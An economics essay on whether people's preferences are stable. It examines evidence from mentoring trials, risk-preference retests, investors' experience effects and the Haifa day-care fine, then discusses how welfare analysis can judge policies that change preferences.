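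The mentors were mostly university students who volunteered for an established German programme called "Balu und Du". They typically spent an afternoon a week with the child for up to a year, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. On average, a mentor and child met about 23 times and spent 92 hours together.

In three dictator games, the children then divided tokens between themselves and a child they did not know. They could exchange the tokens for toys, and the other children really received their share. The children also answered three questions about how much they trusted people, and their mothers rated how considerate and helpful the children were. Kosse and colleagues combined the results into a single score for what they call prosociality.

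Soon after the programme ended, children who had received the offer scored 27 per cent of a standard deviation higher than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, this gain would move a child from the middle of the control group to about its 61st percentile. The gain was enough to close the gap with children from better-off families. Two years later, the difference between the offer and control groups was still 22 per cent of a standard deviation.

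Over those two years, scores rose by an average of 44 per cent of a standard deviation across all the children, whether or not they had a mentor. Without the control group, a researcher would have mistaken some of the increase that came with age for an effect of the programme.

The estimate probably understates the effect of having a mentor, because about a quarter of the children offered a mentor never got one, for reasons such as a local shortage of volunteers. Kosse and colleagues kept these children in the comparison because their families might differ from the rest, so leaving them out would have undone the random assignment. For children who actually had a mentor, they estimate an effect of about 40 per cent of a standard deviation.

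About 85 per cent of the families interviewed at the start returned after the programme, and 84 per cent of these took part two years later. Dropping out was unrelated to the offer of a mentor or to how prosocial the child had been at the start, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

A more serious problem is that the combined score mixes preferences with beliefs. Trusting people means expecting them to behave well, so a child who has met a kind student may become more trusting without caring any more about others. Sharing in the dictator games rose significantly, the rise in trust was borderline significant, and the mothers' ratings did not rise significantly. The sharing is the best evidence of a changed preference, because the child who received the tokens was anonymous and could not return the favour. The children might instead have learned that adults approve of sharing, but they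 had no obvious reason to connect the games with the programme, since the interviewers never mentioned it and did not know who had a mentor.

This result comes much closer to passing Bowles's test than the studies he had in 1998, because the children behaved differently after the mentors had left, in a setting unrelated to the mentors. Falk, Abeler and Kosse found an even longer-lasting effect in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*. They randomly enrolled children in a year-long mentoring programme, and about four years after it ended, the mentored children were significantly more honest in an experiment.

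Kosse and colleagues attribute roughly 40 per cent of the effect on prosociality to the example of an unusually prosocial adult, and another 20 per cent to more time spent on activities such as conversation and games. These figures are less certain than the overall effect, because the study randomized which families were offered a mentor, but not how prosocial each mentor was or how the mentor and child spent their time together.

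The mentoring had no detectable effect on the children's patience or willingness to take risks. One possible explanation is that children copy the adults around them, and the mentors were much more prosocial than the mothers but hardly differed from them in patience or willingness to take risks. If so, unusually patient mentors might have made the children more patient. Patience and attitudes to risk may also be harder to change than prosociality. A trial that randomly assigned children to more and less patient mentors could help to decide between these explanations.

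The trial is weaker evidence about people in general. The families had volunteered, the children were at an age when generosity is developing anyway, and nobody knows whether 92 hours with a kind student would have the same effect on a 50-year-old.

### Retesting attitudes to risk

Most evidence on whether adult preferences are stable concerns risk. Researchers measure the same people's willingness to take risks twice and calculate the retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same relative position and 0 if the first result doesn't help predict the second. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues compiled such data for 358 measures and 579,114 people in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*.

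Bagaïni and colleagues divided measures of risk preference into three kinds. The first asks people how willing they are to take risks, and the second asks how often they do risky things, such as drinking. The third has people make choices, usually between gambles for money. For each kind, the researchers estimated reliability, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. They also calculated how well different measures of the same kind agree with each other.

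| Kind of measure | Example | Estimated reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Are you generally willing to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported behaviour | Drinks in the past seven days | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in a task | Share of risky choices among lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Lottery tasks are the least reliable measures, although economists have long preferred them because people make actual choices and often win real money. Self-descriptions are almost as reliable as personality questionnaires. Reliability varies widely around these averages, particularly for reported behaviour, where it ranges from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical conduct.

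Even a reliable report of behaviour may not reliably measure preference. For example, someone who smokes the same amount for ten years may have come to fear cancer and want to quit but be unable to.

### How error can look like change

Random error lowers a retest correlation even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a thousand people have fixed attitudes to risk, and those attitudes have a variance of 1. They take a lottery test twice, and each time slips, misreadings and arbitrary choices add random error with a variance of 3. The correlation between the two sets of results will be about 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. An economist who ignored the error would conclude that almost everyone's attitude to risk had changed.

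Measurement error can also make preferences appear to shift in a particular direction. If the economist retests only the people who seemed most cautious, many of them will have scored high partly by chance. With a reliability of 0.25, people who scored 40 points above average for caution will tend to score only about 10 points above average the next time. If they took a course on investing between the tests, the course would appear to have made them bolder. A control group chosen at random from the same people would protect against this mistake, because its scores would fall by about as much without the course.

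Researchers can separate measurement error from real changes in preferences by retesting people after intervals of different lengths. Random error lowers the retest correlation as much after a month as after ten years, whereas lasting changes build up and lower it further over time. In a simple model, the retest correlation equals the measure's reliability times the correlation between the underlying preferences at the two dates. Suppose a measure has a reliability of 0.6, and its retest correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.36 after ten. The correlation between the underlying preferences is then 0.54/0.6 = 0.9 after one year and 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 after ten.

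Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model built on the same idea. They found that retest correlations fall substantially as the interval between tests grows, especially for self-descriptions and reported behaviour, so people's relative positions do change. They also found considerable long-term stability. Self-descriptions are most stable in middle age. For lottery tasks, stability shows no clear pattern with age, but the tasks contain so much error that a modest pattern would be hard to see.

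This method cannot distinguish a real change in preferences that lasts only a day or two from measurement error, because such a change does not build up over time. If a man is cautious on Monday after a sleepless night and bold on Friday, his preferences will look fixed and the test unreliable. Whether to call his Monday mood a preference depends on what an economist wants to explain. The mood matters for explaining a decision to sell shares that day, but much less for explaining his choice of career.

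### Do the tests measure the same thing?

Measures of different kinds hardly agree. For example, the average correlation between self-descriptions and lottery tasks is about 0.1 or lower. Measurement error explains some of this. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, their expected correlation is at most √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39, even if they measure the same trait. But 0.1 is only about a quarter of that limit. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life mattered much more.

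Lottery tasks also correlate weakly with each other, but nearly as strongly as their low reliability allows. Two tasks that each have a reliability of 0.25 can be expected to correlate by at most 0.25, and the average correlation is 0.20. These are rough averages over many different tasks, but they suggest that lottery tasks may measure much the same thing very unreliably.

Low agreement between measures of risk attitude does not show that people lack stable preferences. Someone may climb mountains because she values excitement and keep all her money in a savings account because she does not want to be poor. Her ranking of outcomes can be consistent even though no single number describes her attitude to risk. An economist who measures that attitude with lotteries and uses it to predict whether she will smoke or change jobs is assuming that the same attitude applies to all these choices, and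 the evidence is against this.

### Stable averages

Retest correlations and averages measure different kinds of change. If everyone becomes more cautious by the same amount, the average changes but the retest correlation is still 1. The average can also stay the same when everyone changes, as when the five boldest people in a group of ten swap places with the five most cautious.

In *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth*, Attema, L’haridon and van de Kuilen (2026) used a large Dutch panel to repeat an earlier experiment in which people allocated health or money between two anonymous recipients under risk. The main results were similar. Most people disliked inequality, for example, and were less averse to risk when the outcomes were losses. But individuals' answers in the two rounds were only modestly correlated. Some people's preferences may have changed, while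 others may have answered carelessly in one round. Either way, the averages are a much safer basis for policy than one person's earlier answers are for advising that person.

Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, looked for day-to-day changes in preferences. They surveyed Dutch people during March and December 2020, when the news reported the number of hospital patients with COVID-19 every day. Respondents made 20 decisions about how to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. The interest rate, the delay and the chance of receiving the later payment varied, so Goossens and Knoef could estimate each person's risk aversion and patience.

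Median risk aversion, as measured, barely changed between March and December, going from 1.687 to 1.688, and the median rate at which people discounted the future went from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent a year. Within each month, however, people were more cautious and more patient on days when hospital numbers had risen faster. An unusually large rise, of two standard deviations, was associated with an increase in median risk aversion from 1.687 to 1.774 and a fall in the discount rate from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent.

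The effects of a frightening day in a pandemic are small compared with the differences between people. The middle half of respondents had risk aversion between 1.276 and 2.343, so the increase of 0.087 is about 8 per cent of that range. The change in patience is about 11 per cent of the corresponding range.

It is also uncertain whether anyone's preferences changed. Goossens and Knoef refer to 2,266 individuals, but their counts imply 2,020 people, 246 of whom answered a second time in December. Most people answered on only one day, so the daily figures mainly compare different people. Their estimates of changes within the same person pointed in the same direction, but none was significant at the 5 per cent level. Answers to simpler questions about risk and patience showed no relation to hospital numbers. Goossens and Knoef suggest that these questions were too coarse to detect a relation,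 which is possible, but the result would be the same if no relation existed.

They also found no sign that people expected to die sooner when hospital numbers rose, which rules out one change in belief. But people may still have become more worried about their jobs or the economy. Such a change in expectations could look like a change in attitude to risk, as it could for investors who have lived through a stock-market crash.

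### Differences between countries and generations

Some researchers study stability over much longer periods by comparing populations. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about risk, patience, altruism, trust and willingness to return favours and injuries. Preferences differed substantially between countries, but even more within them. National institutions therefore cannot account for most of the variation between individuals, though differences in schooling and jobs within a country may explain some of it.

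*The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Anke Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) combined several international data sets and found broadly similar patterns across them, along with some systematic differences between methods of measurement. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a research-blog summary of the work, describes the ranking of countries as remarkably stable, meaning that different surveys put countries in a similar order. This makes it less likely that the differences between countries come from the wording of one questionnaire, but it does not show that people in those countries would give the same answers ten years later.

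The combined data cover 116 countries. Populations whose ancestors separated longer ago tend to differ more in patience and willingness to take risks. The blog summary treats this as a sign that parents and communities pass down preferences over many generations, and that conditions such as climate and early farmers' harvests first shaped them. But peoples who separated early also tend to live far apart today, under different governments and in different climates, so the pattern alone cannot show how much of the difference in preferences is inherited and how much comes from present circumstances.

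Differences in preferences between countries can also change. In *Have Preferences Become More Similar Worldwide?*, Kotschy and Sunde (2024) used data on more than 450,000 people in 118 countries and territories. They found that preferences differ less between countries among people born later. As with East and West Germans, a population's preferences can change as one generation replaces another, even if each person's change little after growing up.

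### How long can economists treat preferences as fixed?

It is reasonable to assume that adults' average attitudes to risk and delay stay stable over weeks or months, and probably over a few years. The Dutch medians hardly moved between March and December 2020, despite that year's unusual upheaval. An economist predicting total demand for insurance next year will usually make larger errors about prices and incomes than about changes in attitudes to risk.

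How much an individual's measured preferences change depends on age and on the measure. Middle-aged people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks predict fairly well how they will describe it several years later, but this is less true of twenty-year-olds. A single lottery test is a poor predictor at any age, mainly because of measurement error, and retesting someone with another lottery would not reveal whether their preferences had changed.

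The assumption of fixed preferences is much weaker for views about what the state should do and for children's generosity. German opinion on the state's role changed measurably within five years of the 1997 survey, and mentored children became more generous within a year. An economist needs specific evidence before treating any of these preferences as fixed over a generation or more.

Past stability is also a poor guide to how preferences will respond to a new influence, as with Marshall's listener in the village without an orchestra. Without a mentor, the children from poorer families would have stayed about as far behind the better-off children in generosity. Someone deciding whether to pay for mentors could not treat that gap as fixed, because the programme would close it.

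## When behaviour changes after an experience, is it the wants or the beliefs that changed?

Americans who lived through the Great Depression had a reputation for avoiding shares for the rest of their lives, and survey data support it. Malmendier (2021) reports in *Experience Effects in Finance* that only 13 per cent of those who had been teenagers or young adults at the time held shares, less than half the rate of later generations. They may have come to dislike losses more, which would be a change in preference, or concluded that shares usually do badly, which would be a change in belief.

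### Stock-market returns and the willingness to invest

One generation may differ from others for many reasons, so Malmendier and Nagel, in *Depression Babies*, looked for the same pattern across all ages. They used a survey of American households that ran from the 1960s to 2007. For each head of household, they took the inflation-adjusted return on US shares in every year since that person's birth and calculated a weighted average, the "experienced return". The weight on the return k years ago is

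(age − k)^λ / Σ (age − j)^λ,

where the sum runs over all the years of the person's life so far. If λ is zero, every year counts equally, and if λ is positive, recent years count for more. Malmendier and Nagel let the data determine λ, and the estimate for owning shares was 1.3.

The 2008 crash shows how the formula works. With a λ of 1, which is close to the estimate, the latest year has a weight of 29/435, or 6.7 per cent, for a 30-year-old and 59/1,770, or 3.3 per cent, for a 60-year-old. Shares lost about 36 per cent in 2008, 44 points below their long-run average return of 8.2 per cent. The crash therefore lowered the younger person's experienced return by about 3 points and the older person's by about 1.5. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that, other things equal, this would cut share ownership by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds and about 3 points among 60-year-olds. About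 20 per cent of 30-year-olds owned shares in 2007. The effect fades slowly, and by the time the 30-year-old is 60, the crash has a weight of only 1.7 per cent.

Across the whole sample, people at the 90th percentile of experienced returns were 10.2 percentage points more likely to own shares than people at the 10th. The average ownership rate was 34.2 per cent. *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (Gorman 2009) summarises an earlier version of the study, which found a difference of 10.6 points. That version also found that people with high experienced returns put 5.7 points more of their liquid assets into shares.

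These estimates allow for age, income, wealth and anything that affected everyone in a given year. Some differences in wealth may remain, and people may take more risk because the market has made them richer. But high bond returns also make people richer, and experiencing them did not predict who owned shares. Experience of share returns did not predict who owned bonds either.

The lack of any crossover also counts against a general change in attitude to risk, since people who had become more averse to risk should have avoided long-term bonds too. The main remaining possibilities are that people with poor experiences expect shares in particular to do badly, or that they have come to dislike losing money on shares in particular.

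Surveys from 1998 to 2007 provide direct evidence of pessimism. People whose experienced return was one point higher expected the market to return 0.5 to 0.6 points more over the next year. By that estimate, the 2008 crash would lower a 30-year-old's forecast by 1.5 to 1.8 points. Under the investment rule given earlier, s = m/(av), a saver with risk aversion of 2, a variance of 0.04 and an expected extra return of 6 per cent invests 75 per cent of her wealth. If her expected extra return falls to 4.4 per cent, she invests 55 per cent. A change in beliefs alone could therefore have a large effect. But investors' holdings vary much less with their stated forecasts than this rule predicts, so pessimism may not fully explain their behaviour.

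Malmendier and Nagel write that their analysis "does not attempt to disentangle" preferences from beliefs. They think all their measures of risk taking probably mix the two. Even the survey question about willingness to take financial risks does, because anyone who expects poor returns has a good reason to answer no.

A stated forecast might also mix wants with beliefs. An investor who dreads a crash might report it as likelier than she thinks it is, much as the farmer who needed money in a drought did best by overstating the chance of one. Adam, Matveev and Nagel tested two versions of this idea in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?* If people adjusted their forecasts fully for risk, they would forecast the same return on shares as on a safe asset, but they reliably forecast a much higher return on shares. If they always leaned towards the worst case, their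 forecasts would always be too pessimistic, but they are not. These results make it more reasonable to treat the forecasts as beliefs, although people could confuse hopes and fears with expectations in other ways.

Malmendier prefers to model these effects as changes in belief, because almost every study of them includes direct evidence that beliefs changed. She does not rule out that preferences changed too. The investors in her model know the full history of returns but give extra weight to the years they lived through. A standard Bayesian learner would instead draw the same conclusions from reading about a depression as from living through it, apart from any effect on the learner's own finances. Malmendier finds the same habit among experts, including members of the committee that sets US interest rates, whose inflation forecasts lean towards their own experience.

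In Germany, the effect may depend on which economy people grew up in. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that the economic growth people had experienced predicted whether they owned shares, but only among those who grew up in the West. We would expect this if people learn from experience, because growth under central planning is a poor guide to the prospects of privately owned companies. But East Germans had lived in a market economy only since reunification, so they had less relevant experience and an effect would be harder to detect.

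### A crash in the laboratory

In the survey data, everyone who lived through a crash also lived through the rest of that period's history. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2024), in *What makes depression babies different*, instead created a crash in an experimental market. Some participants experienced it as investors, while others learned about it from graphs. All then invested and were paid for accurate predictions of the market's future value.

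Participants who had experienced the crash took less risk afterwards than those who had only seen the graphs. But there was no discernible difference between the groups' expectations or risk preferences that could explain this. Across participants, risk taking was related to measured risk preferences but not to expectations. This is weak evidence that the crash changed preferences, because cautious people would take less risk whether or not they had experienced one.

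Something must have changed, since the two groups invested differently. Preferences may have shifted by too little for the measures to detect, because tests of risk preference contain a lot of random error, as the retests in the previous section showed. Or beliefs may have changed in a way that can't be seen in people's predictions of the market's future value. Suppose an investor first expects a gain of 10 per cent or a loss of 2 per cent with equal chances, and after a crash expects a gain of 30 per cent or a loss of 22 per cent. Her average forecast is 4 per cent both times, but if she dislikes risk she now has good reason to invest less. Her belief about the range of outcomes has changed, but measuring her average forecast and her preferences would not reveal it.

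The laboratory result is compatible with the survey evidence of pessimism, because a brief crash with small stakes may affect people differently from years of poor returns. But it means economists cannot assume one of the two standard explanations will show up whenever an experience changes behaviour.

### A fine for late parents

A change in incentives can raise the same question. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock. If parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children, but the contract mentioned no penalty.

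For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The weekly counts give the following averages.

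| Period | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations.

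The first explanation is that parents learned something about the manager. Suppose an extra half-hour is worth 15 shekels to a mother. Before the fine, she fears a one-in-fifty chance that coming late will lose her child's place, which is worth 1,000 shekels to her. Lateness then has an expected cost of 20 shekels, so she comes on time. When the manager introduces a 10-shekel fine, she concludes that nothing worse will happen, so she comes late. After the fine ends, lateness costs her nothing, and she keeps coming late. Her preferences have not changed.

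On the second explanation, the mother never feared losing the place. She came on time because she would have felt guilty about exploiting a teacher's kindness, and she would have paid 20 shekels to avoid that guilt. Once there is a fine, she sees the extra time as a service she can buy for 10 shekels without guilt. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives this explanation and compares buying lateness with buying vegetables or ice cream.

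Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not refute either explanation. Even the second explanation does not require a change in preference. The mother may want to avoid exploiting people as much as ever, but now believe that using a paid service doesn't exploit anyone. Her preference has changed only if she has come to care less about exploiting a teacher's kindness.

Lateness persisted after the fine ended in week 16, so parents were not responding only to an incentive or frame that lasted as long as the fine. They could have kept either a new belief about the manager or a new attitude to teachers. A new belief explains the persistence more easily, because parents had no reason to forget that the manager was mild. To explain it by guilt, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", so that parents keep treating the teacher's time as something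 to buy even when its price is zero. They admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

They also mention a possible explanation that requires no lasting change in anyone's attitude to teachers or beliefs about the manager. If several parents are late, the teacher has to stay anyway, and one more late parent barely inconveniences her further. Frequent lateness could then sustain itself after its original cause had gone.

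Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with records for each family in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Lateness again rose under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further when the fine ended. The 10-shekel fine had probably deterred some lateness, but its other effects increased lateness by more. Lateness increased most among the families that had been late most often before the fine. These parents may have valued the time most or felt the least guilt, so the family records do not show which explanation is right either.

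### When payments and fines help

Fines do not always backfire. When researchers described the day-care case to online survey respondents, the respondents said they would be late less often once a fine was introduced, and they returned to their earlier answers when it was withdrawn. Answers about an imaginary day-care centre are weaker evidence than a count of real arrivals, but they are a reason not to generalise from the Haifa study.

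The size of the payment matters too. Gneezy and Rustichini asked people to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing, but those promised 1 or 3 shekels did better.

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tried to isolate the mechanism. They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who then refused to do it kept the payment but left a partner with extra work. In some versions of the contract, people who refused had to pay the partner a fine. The fine made no difference on average, but it made people who generally cared about others less likely to do the task and more selfish people more likely to do it. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, people who cared about others became more likely to do the task.

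Kornhauser and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that people treat a fine paid to the partner as a price. The contract stated the fine for refusing, so participants had less reason than the Haifa parents to fear an unknown penalty. However, the fine also compensates the partner for the extra work, so a considerate person may refuse more readily without caring any less about her partner. The payment changes the outcome of refusing, but her ranking of outcomes could be the same as before.

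People also draw conclusions from who benefits from a punishment. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, found that selfish behaviour carries less social stigma when the person who punishes it may profit from doing so. In Haifa, the fines went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed late received nothing extra. Some parents may therefore have thought that the fine was a way to make money and that other people would not blame them for being late, which would again be a change in belief.

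### Separating a new want from a new belief

The woman in the earlier example saw even odds of gaining £200 or losing £100 on a fund. After a crash, she sells. To find out why, an economist could offer her a coin-toss bet with the same payoffs. If she trusts the coin but refuses a bet she would have taken before the crash, her estimate of the odds cannot be the reason. If she still takes the bet, she has probably become more pessimistic about the fund.

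The coin test also has limitations. She may mind losing money on shares more than before but feel the same as ever about losing it on a coin. She may also refuse the coin because the crash left her unable to afford a £100 loss, which is a change in her constraints. A single choice between gambles is a noisy measure, so the economist would have to test many people, including some who had not been through a crash.

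Asking her directly for the odds, with a reward for accuracy, provides the other half of the comparison. This works best if she gives probabilities for a range of outcomes, since an average alone would miss a fear of extremes. The reward can still distort her answer if money is worth more to her after a crash than after a boom.

Even perfect measurements of wants and beliefs would not always show how much each contributed to a change in behaviour. When the crash changed both the woman's estimate of the odds and her attitude to losses, the fund's value to her fell from £50 to −£100.

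| | Counts losses once | Counts losses three times |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good year is 0.5 | £50 | −£50 |
| Probability of a good year is 0.4 | £20 | −£100 |

The change in belief accounts for £30 of the £150 fall if the economist changes the belief first, and £50 if he changes the preference first. The two changes reinforce each other, because an increase in the perceived chance of a loss matters more to someone who minds losses more. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the fall between them.

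A third method is to correct the belief and see whether the earlier behaviour returns. The economist could show the woman a long record of returns. He then has to measure her estimate of the odds again, because people may give little weight to figures that conflict with their own experience, as Malmendier argues. If her estimate recovers and she buys again, pessimism probably explains why she sold. If it recovers and she still refuses to buy, something else must have changed. If she refuses and her estimate hasn't recovered, he has learned little about her preferences.

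A researcher could give day-care parents the information without the fine. Managers who had never charged a fine would tell parents that no child would lose their place because of lateness. If lateness doubled without a fine, that would support the first explanation of the Haifa result. Other centres could introduce the fine but warn that a child might still lose their place for repeated lateness. If lateness rose there as well, that would count against that explanation. The messages would need careful wording, because parents might take "no child will lose their place" to mean that teachers do not mind waiting.

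Researchers can also look at what people do in a new setting, as Bowles proposed. A parent who moves her child to another day-care centre does not know how strict the new manager is. If she was punctual before the fine at the old centre but is late at the new one from the first week, her attitude to teachers may have changed, or she may have concluded that day-care managers in general are lenient. Punctuality at the new centre would fit the information explanation, but she could also have lost consideration only for the teachers at the old one. The stock and bond results are ambiguous in the same way.

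The methods are most useful together. If a researcher found that people's estimates of the odds had recovered and their finances had not changed, but they still refused both the fund and an equivalent bet on a coin, that would be good evidence that their preferences had changed.

### Believing what one wants to be true

All of these methods treat a measured change in belief as an alternative to a change in preference, although a preference can also cause a belief. For example, an investor who has come to hate losing money on shares may look for reasons to avoid them and end up convinced that they will fall, which would be a motivated belief.

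Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each predicted what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. Students playing the motorcyclist predicted about $18,500 more than those playing the driver when they learned their roles before reading the papers, and about $7,000 more when they learned them afterwards.

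Both sides had the same evidence and the same reward for predicting correctly. Their roles gave them different interests, and when students learned their roles affected how strongly those interests influenced their predictions. Students who knew their role while reading the evidence probably noticed or remembered whatever helped their side. The experiment changed what students wanted from one case, not their deeper preferences, so it does not show that a lasting change in preference would have as large an effect.

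Motivated beliefs complicate the evidence on investors. Investors could become pessimistic after poor returns because they have learned from them, or because they have come to dislike shares and this dislike has affected their beliefs. Their forecasts would be the same in both cases. Asking them about something they have no stake in, such as share prices in a country where they will never invest, would help, though their experience at home may reasonably inform that forecast too. A better test would follow the same people over time to see whether their beliefs changed before or after any change in how they chose between gambles with known odds.

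### How often could it be learning?

Outside the laboratory, an experience strong enough to change what people want nearly always also teaches them something. Workers find out whether managers listen to them, citizens find out what a government does for them, and investors find out how far shares can fall. Learning could therefore at least partly explain most of the field evidence that economists cite for endogenous preferences. It could fully explain the effect of the day-care fine. For share ownership, the survey forecasts make it likely that beliefs explain an important part of the effect, though nobody has shown that they explain all of it. Learning could also have contributed to the results of the German division studies.

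Learning is a much less convincing explanation when people know exactly what each choice will produce, nobody can reward or punish them later, and the experience has nothing to do with the choice they face. The mentoring trial came close to meeting these conditions, but few other studies have.

When learning could explain a study's results, a change in preference could usually explain them equally well, so such studies don't show that preferences rarely change. Where nobody has measured both beliefs and preferences, it is safest to say only that the experience changed behaviour for a reason that is still unknown.

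That is often enough to predict what people will do while conditions stay the same, but it isn't enough to choose a remedy. If the Haifa parents had learned that the manager was lenient, she could get them to come on time again by making clear that they would lose their place if they were repeatedly late. If they had stopped seeing the teacher's staying late as a kindness, a harsher penalty might keep them punctual only while it lasted, and she might do better to remind them that the teacher was waiting.

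## How can a policy be judged if it changes the preferences it is judged by?

The manager of a Haifa day-care centre wanted parents to arrive on time, so she could judge the fine by counting late arrivals. But welfare analysis usually judges a policy by people's own preference rankings, and this standard becomes ambiguous when the policy changes those rankings. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) raises the problem for large interventions, such as environmental policies. A new tram network, for example, might lead people to care less about owning a car.

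Suppose a town can build either a concert hall or a sports ground on an empty field. After some years, residents would care more about music if the town had built the hall, or about sport if it had built the ground. The table shows how much a typical resident values each outcome, by her present preferences and by those she would have after each project.

| Preferences | Concert hall | Sports ground | Empty field |
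|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| After years with the hall | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| After years with the ground | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Whichever project the town builds, she will think it chose well, because each project creates preferences that favor it. She will prefer the hall by 7 to 3 if the town builds the hall, and the ground by 9 to 2 if it builds the ground.

We can't choose the ground just because it would leave her with 9 rather than the hall's 7. The unit is arbitrary, as with Savage's utilities, so we can double every number in the second row without changing the preferences, and the hall then scores 14. Adding up the two future rows fails for the same reason. The hall gets 7 + 2 = 9 and the ground gets 3 + 9 = 12, but after the doubling the totals are 16 and 15. Counting the residents who get what they want doesn't help either, because everyone ends up with the project she likes best,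 whichever is built. Albert and Hahnel compare someone whose preferences have changed to a new person, and economists have no agreed way to compare two people's utilities.

### Earlier preferences

If the council judges both projects by residents' present preferences, it will build the hall, since 6 is more than 5. Under this rule, nobody can make a bad project look good by changing people's minds afterwards.

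However, the answer depends on when preferences are measured. If an earlier council had built the ground, residents would now value it at 9 and the hall at 2. Their present preferences also reflect what the town happened to offer before. In a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote, von Weizsäcker argues that society should not treat preferences as decisive if they owe much to "lack of imagination how a different world would look".

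Von Weizsäcker tried to judge outcomes by people's current preferences without relying on their preferences at a single date. He counted one pattern of consumption as better than another if a person could move from the second to the first by steps that each seemed an improvement at the time. Pollak objected with the example of a non-smoker who would refuse to smoke three packs a day but would choose half a pack over none. Once he is used to half a pack, he prefers a whole one, and so on until he smokes three. By von Weizsäcker's criterion, he is then better off than he was as a non-smoker. Pollak thought the man had merely failed to understand how habits form. Albert and Hahnel begin their chapter with a similar image from the philosopher Jon Elster, of a walker who can reach any point without going uphill because the hills move as he walks.

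### Later preferences

The council could instead use the preferences residents will have once they have lived with the project. People often judge schooling this way. An adult who reads for pleasure is a better judge of her reading lessons than she was at six, when she wanted to go out and play.

But whether the council builds the hall or the ground, people will later approve of it, so their later preferences can't help the council choose. They would approve of a car park too if the council could persuade them to want one. Pollak returned to the subject in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis* (1978) and saw that this problem threatens a central result of welfare economics. Under strict assumptions, competitive markets give people what they want, as far as resources, technology and other people's wants allow. If wants are malleable enough, Pollak wrote, this may be true simply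 because "people come to want what they get". Gintis similarly asked whether such a result has any moral significance when preferences are endogenous. A close match between what people want and what an economy supplies is much less impressive if their wants have adjusted to the supply.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster examined one way this happens. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if a person has unintentionally adjusted it to what she can get. If the council judged by the fox's later preferences, it would have no reason to give him a ladder.

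### Only where both agree

A more cautious council could act only where all the sets of preferences agree. In all three rows of the table, both projects rank above the empty field, so the council should build something. It cannot justify leaving the field empty by saying that preferences are too unstable to follow.

The rule does not determine which project to build, and it becomes less useful as the council considers more possible futures. If residents might come to value the quiet of the field above everything else, the council can no longer even conclude that it should build.

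### A deeper preference

The council would have a common standard if residents had a deeper preference that never changed, as Becker assumed. For example, if they had always wanted good company above all, the council could ask which project would provide more of it.

The deeper preference is hard to identify. Pollak distinguished conditional preferences, which rank purchases given a person's circumstances and past consumption, from unconditional ones, which also rank those circumstances. A music lover's purchases show which concerts she prefers given her love of music, but not whether she would rather be a music lover with a concert hall or a sports lover with a sports ground. Pollak concluded that welfare judgements require unconditional preferences, and that economists cannot infer these from market behaviour.

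Albert and Hahnel reply that people can deliberately shape their own later preferences. They would judge choices by the lifetime preferences of a person who foresees how each choice will change her. They compare this correction to human-capital theory, which counts later earnings as part of the return on schooling. Pollak agreed that the approach suits people who foresee such changes, but thought it was paternalistic to apply it to people who insist on ignoring them. In the town's case, the council would also need to know how much better or worse off a resident is as a music lover than as a sports lover, which the table could not show.

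Gintis suggested that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone might want to care more about poetry because it is cheap and people who love it seem to get a lot from it. He proposed a "complete" ranking that combines such wishes with the person's ranking of goods. If a resident would like to become a keen sportswoman and values that at 2 points, the ground is worth 7 to her and the hall 6. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists could use evidence of such wishes to refine their welfare rankings. But a few years of concerts might change the resident's wish too, and the council would again have to decide which date's preferences to use.

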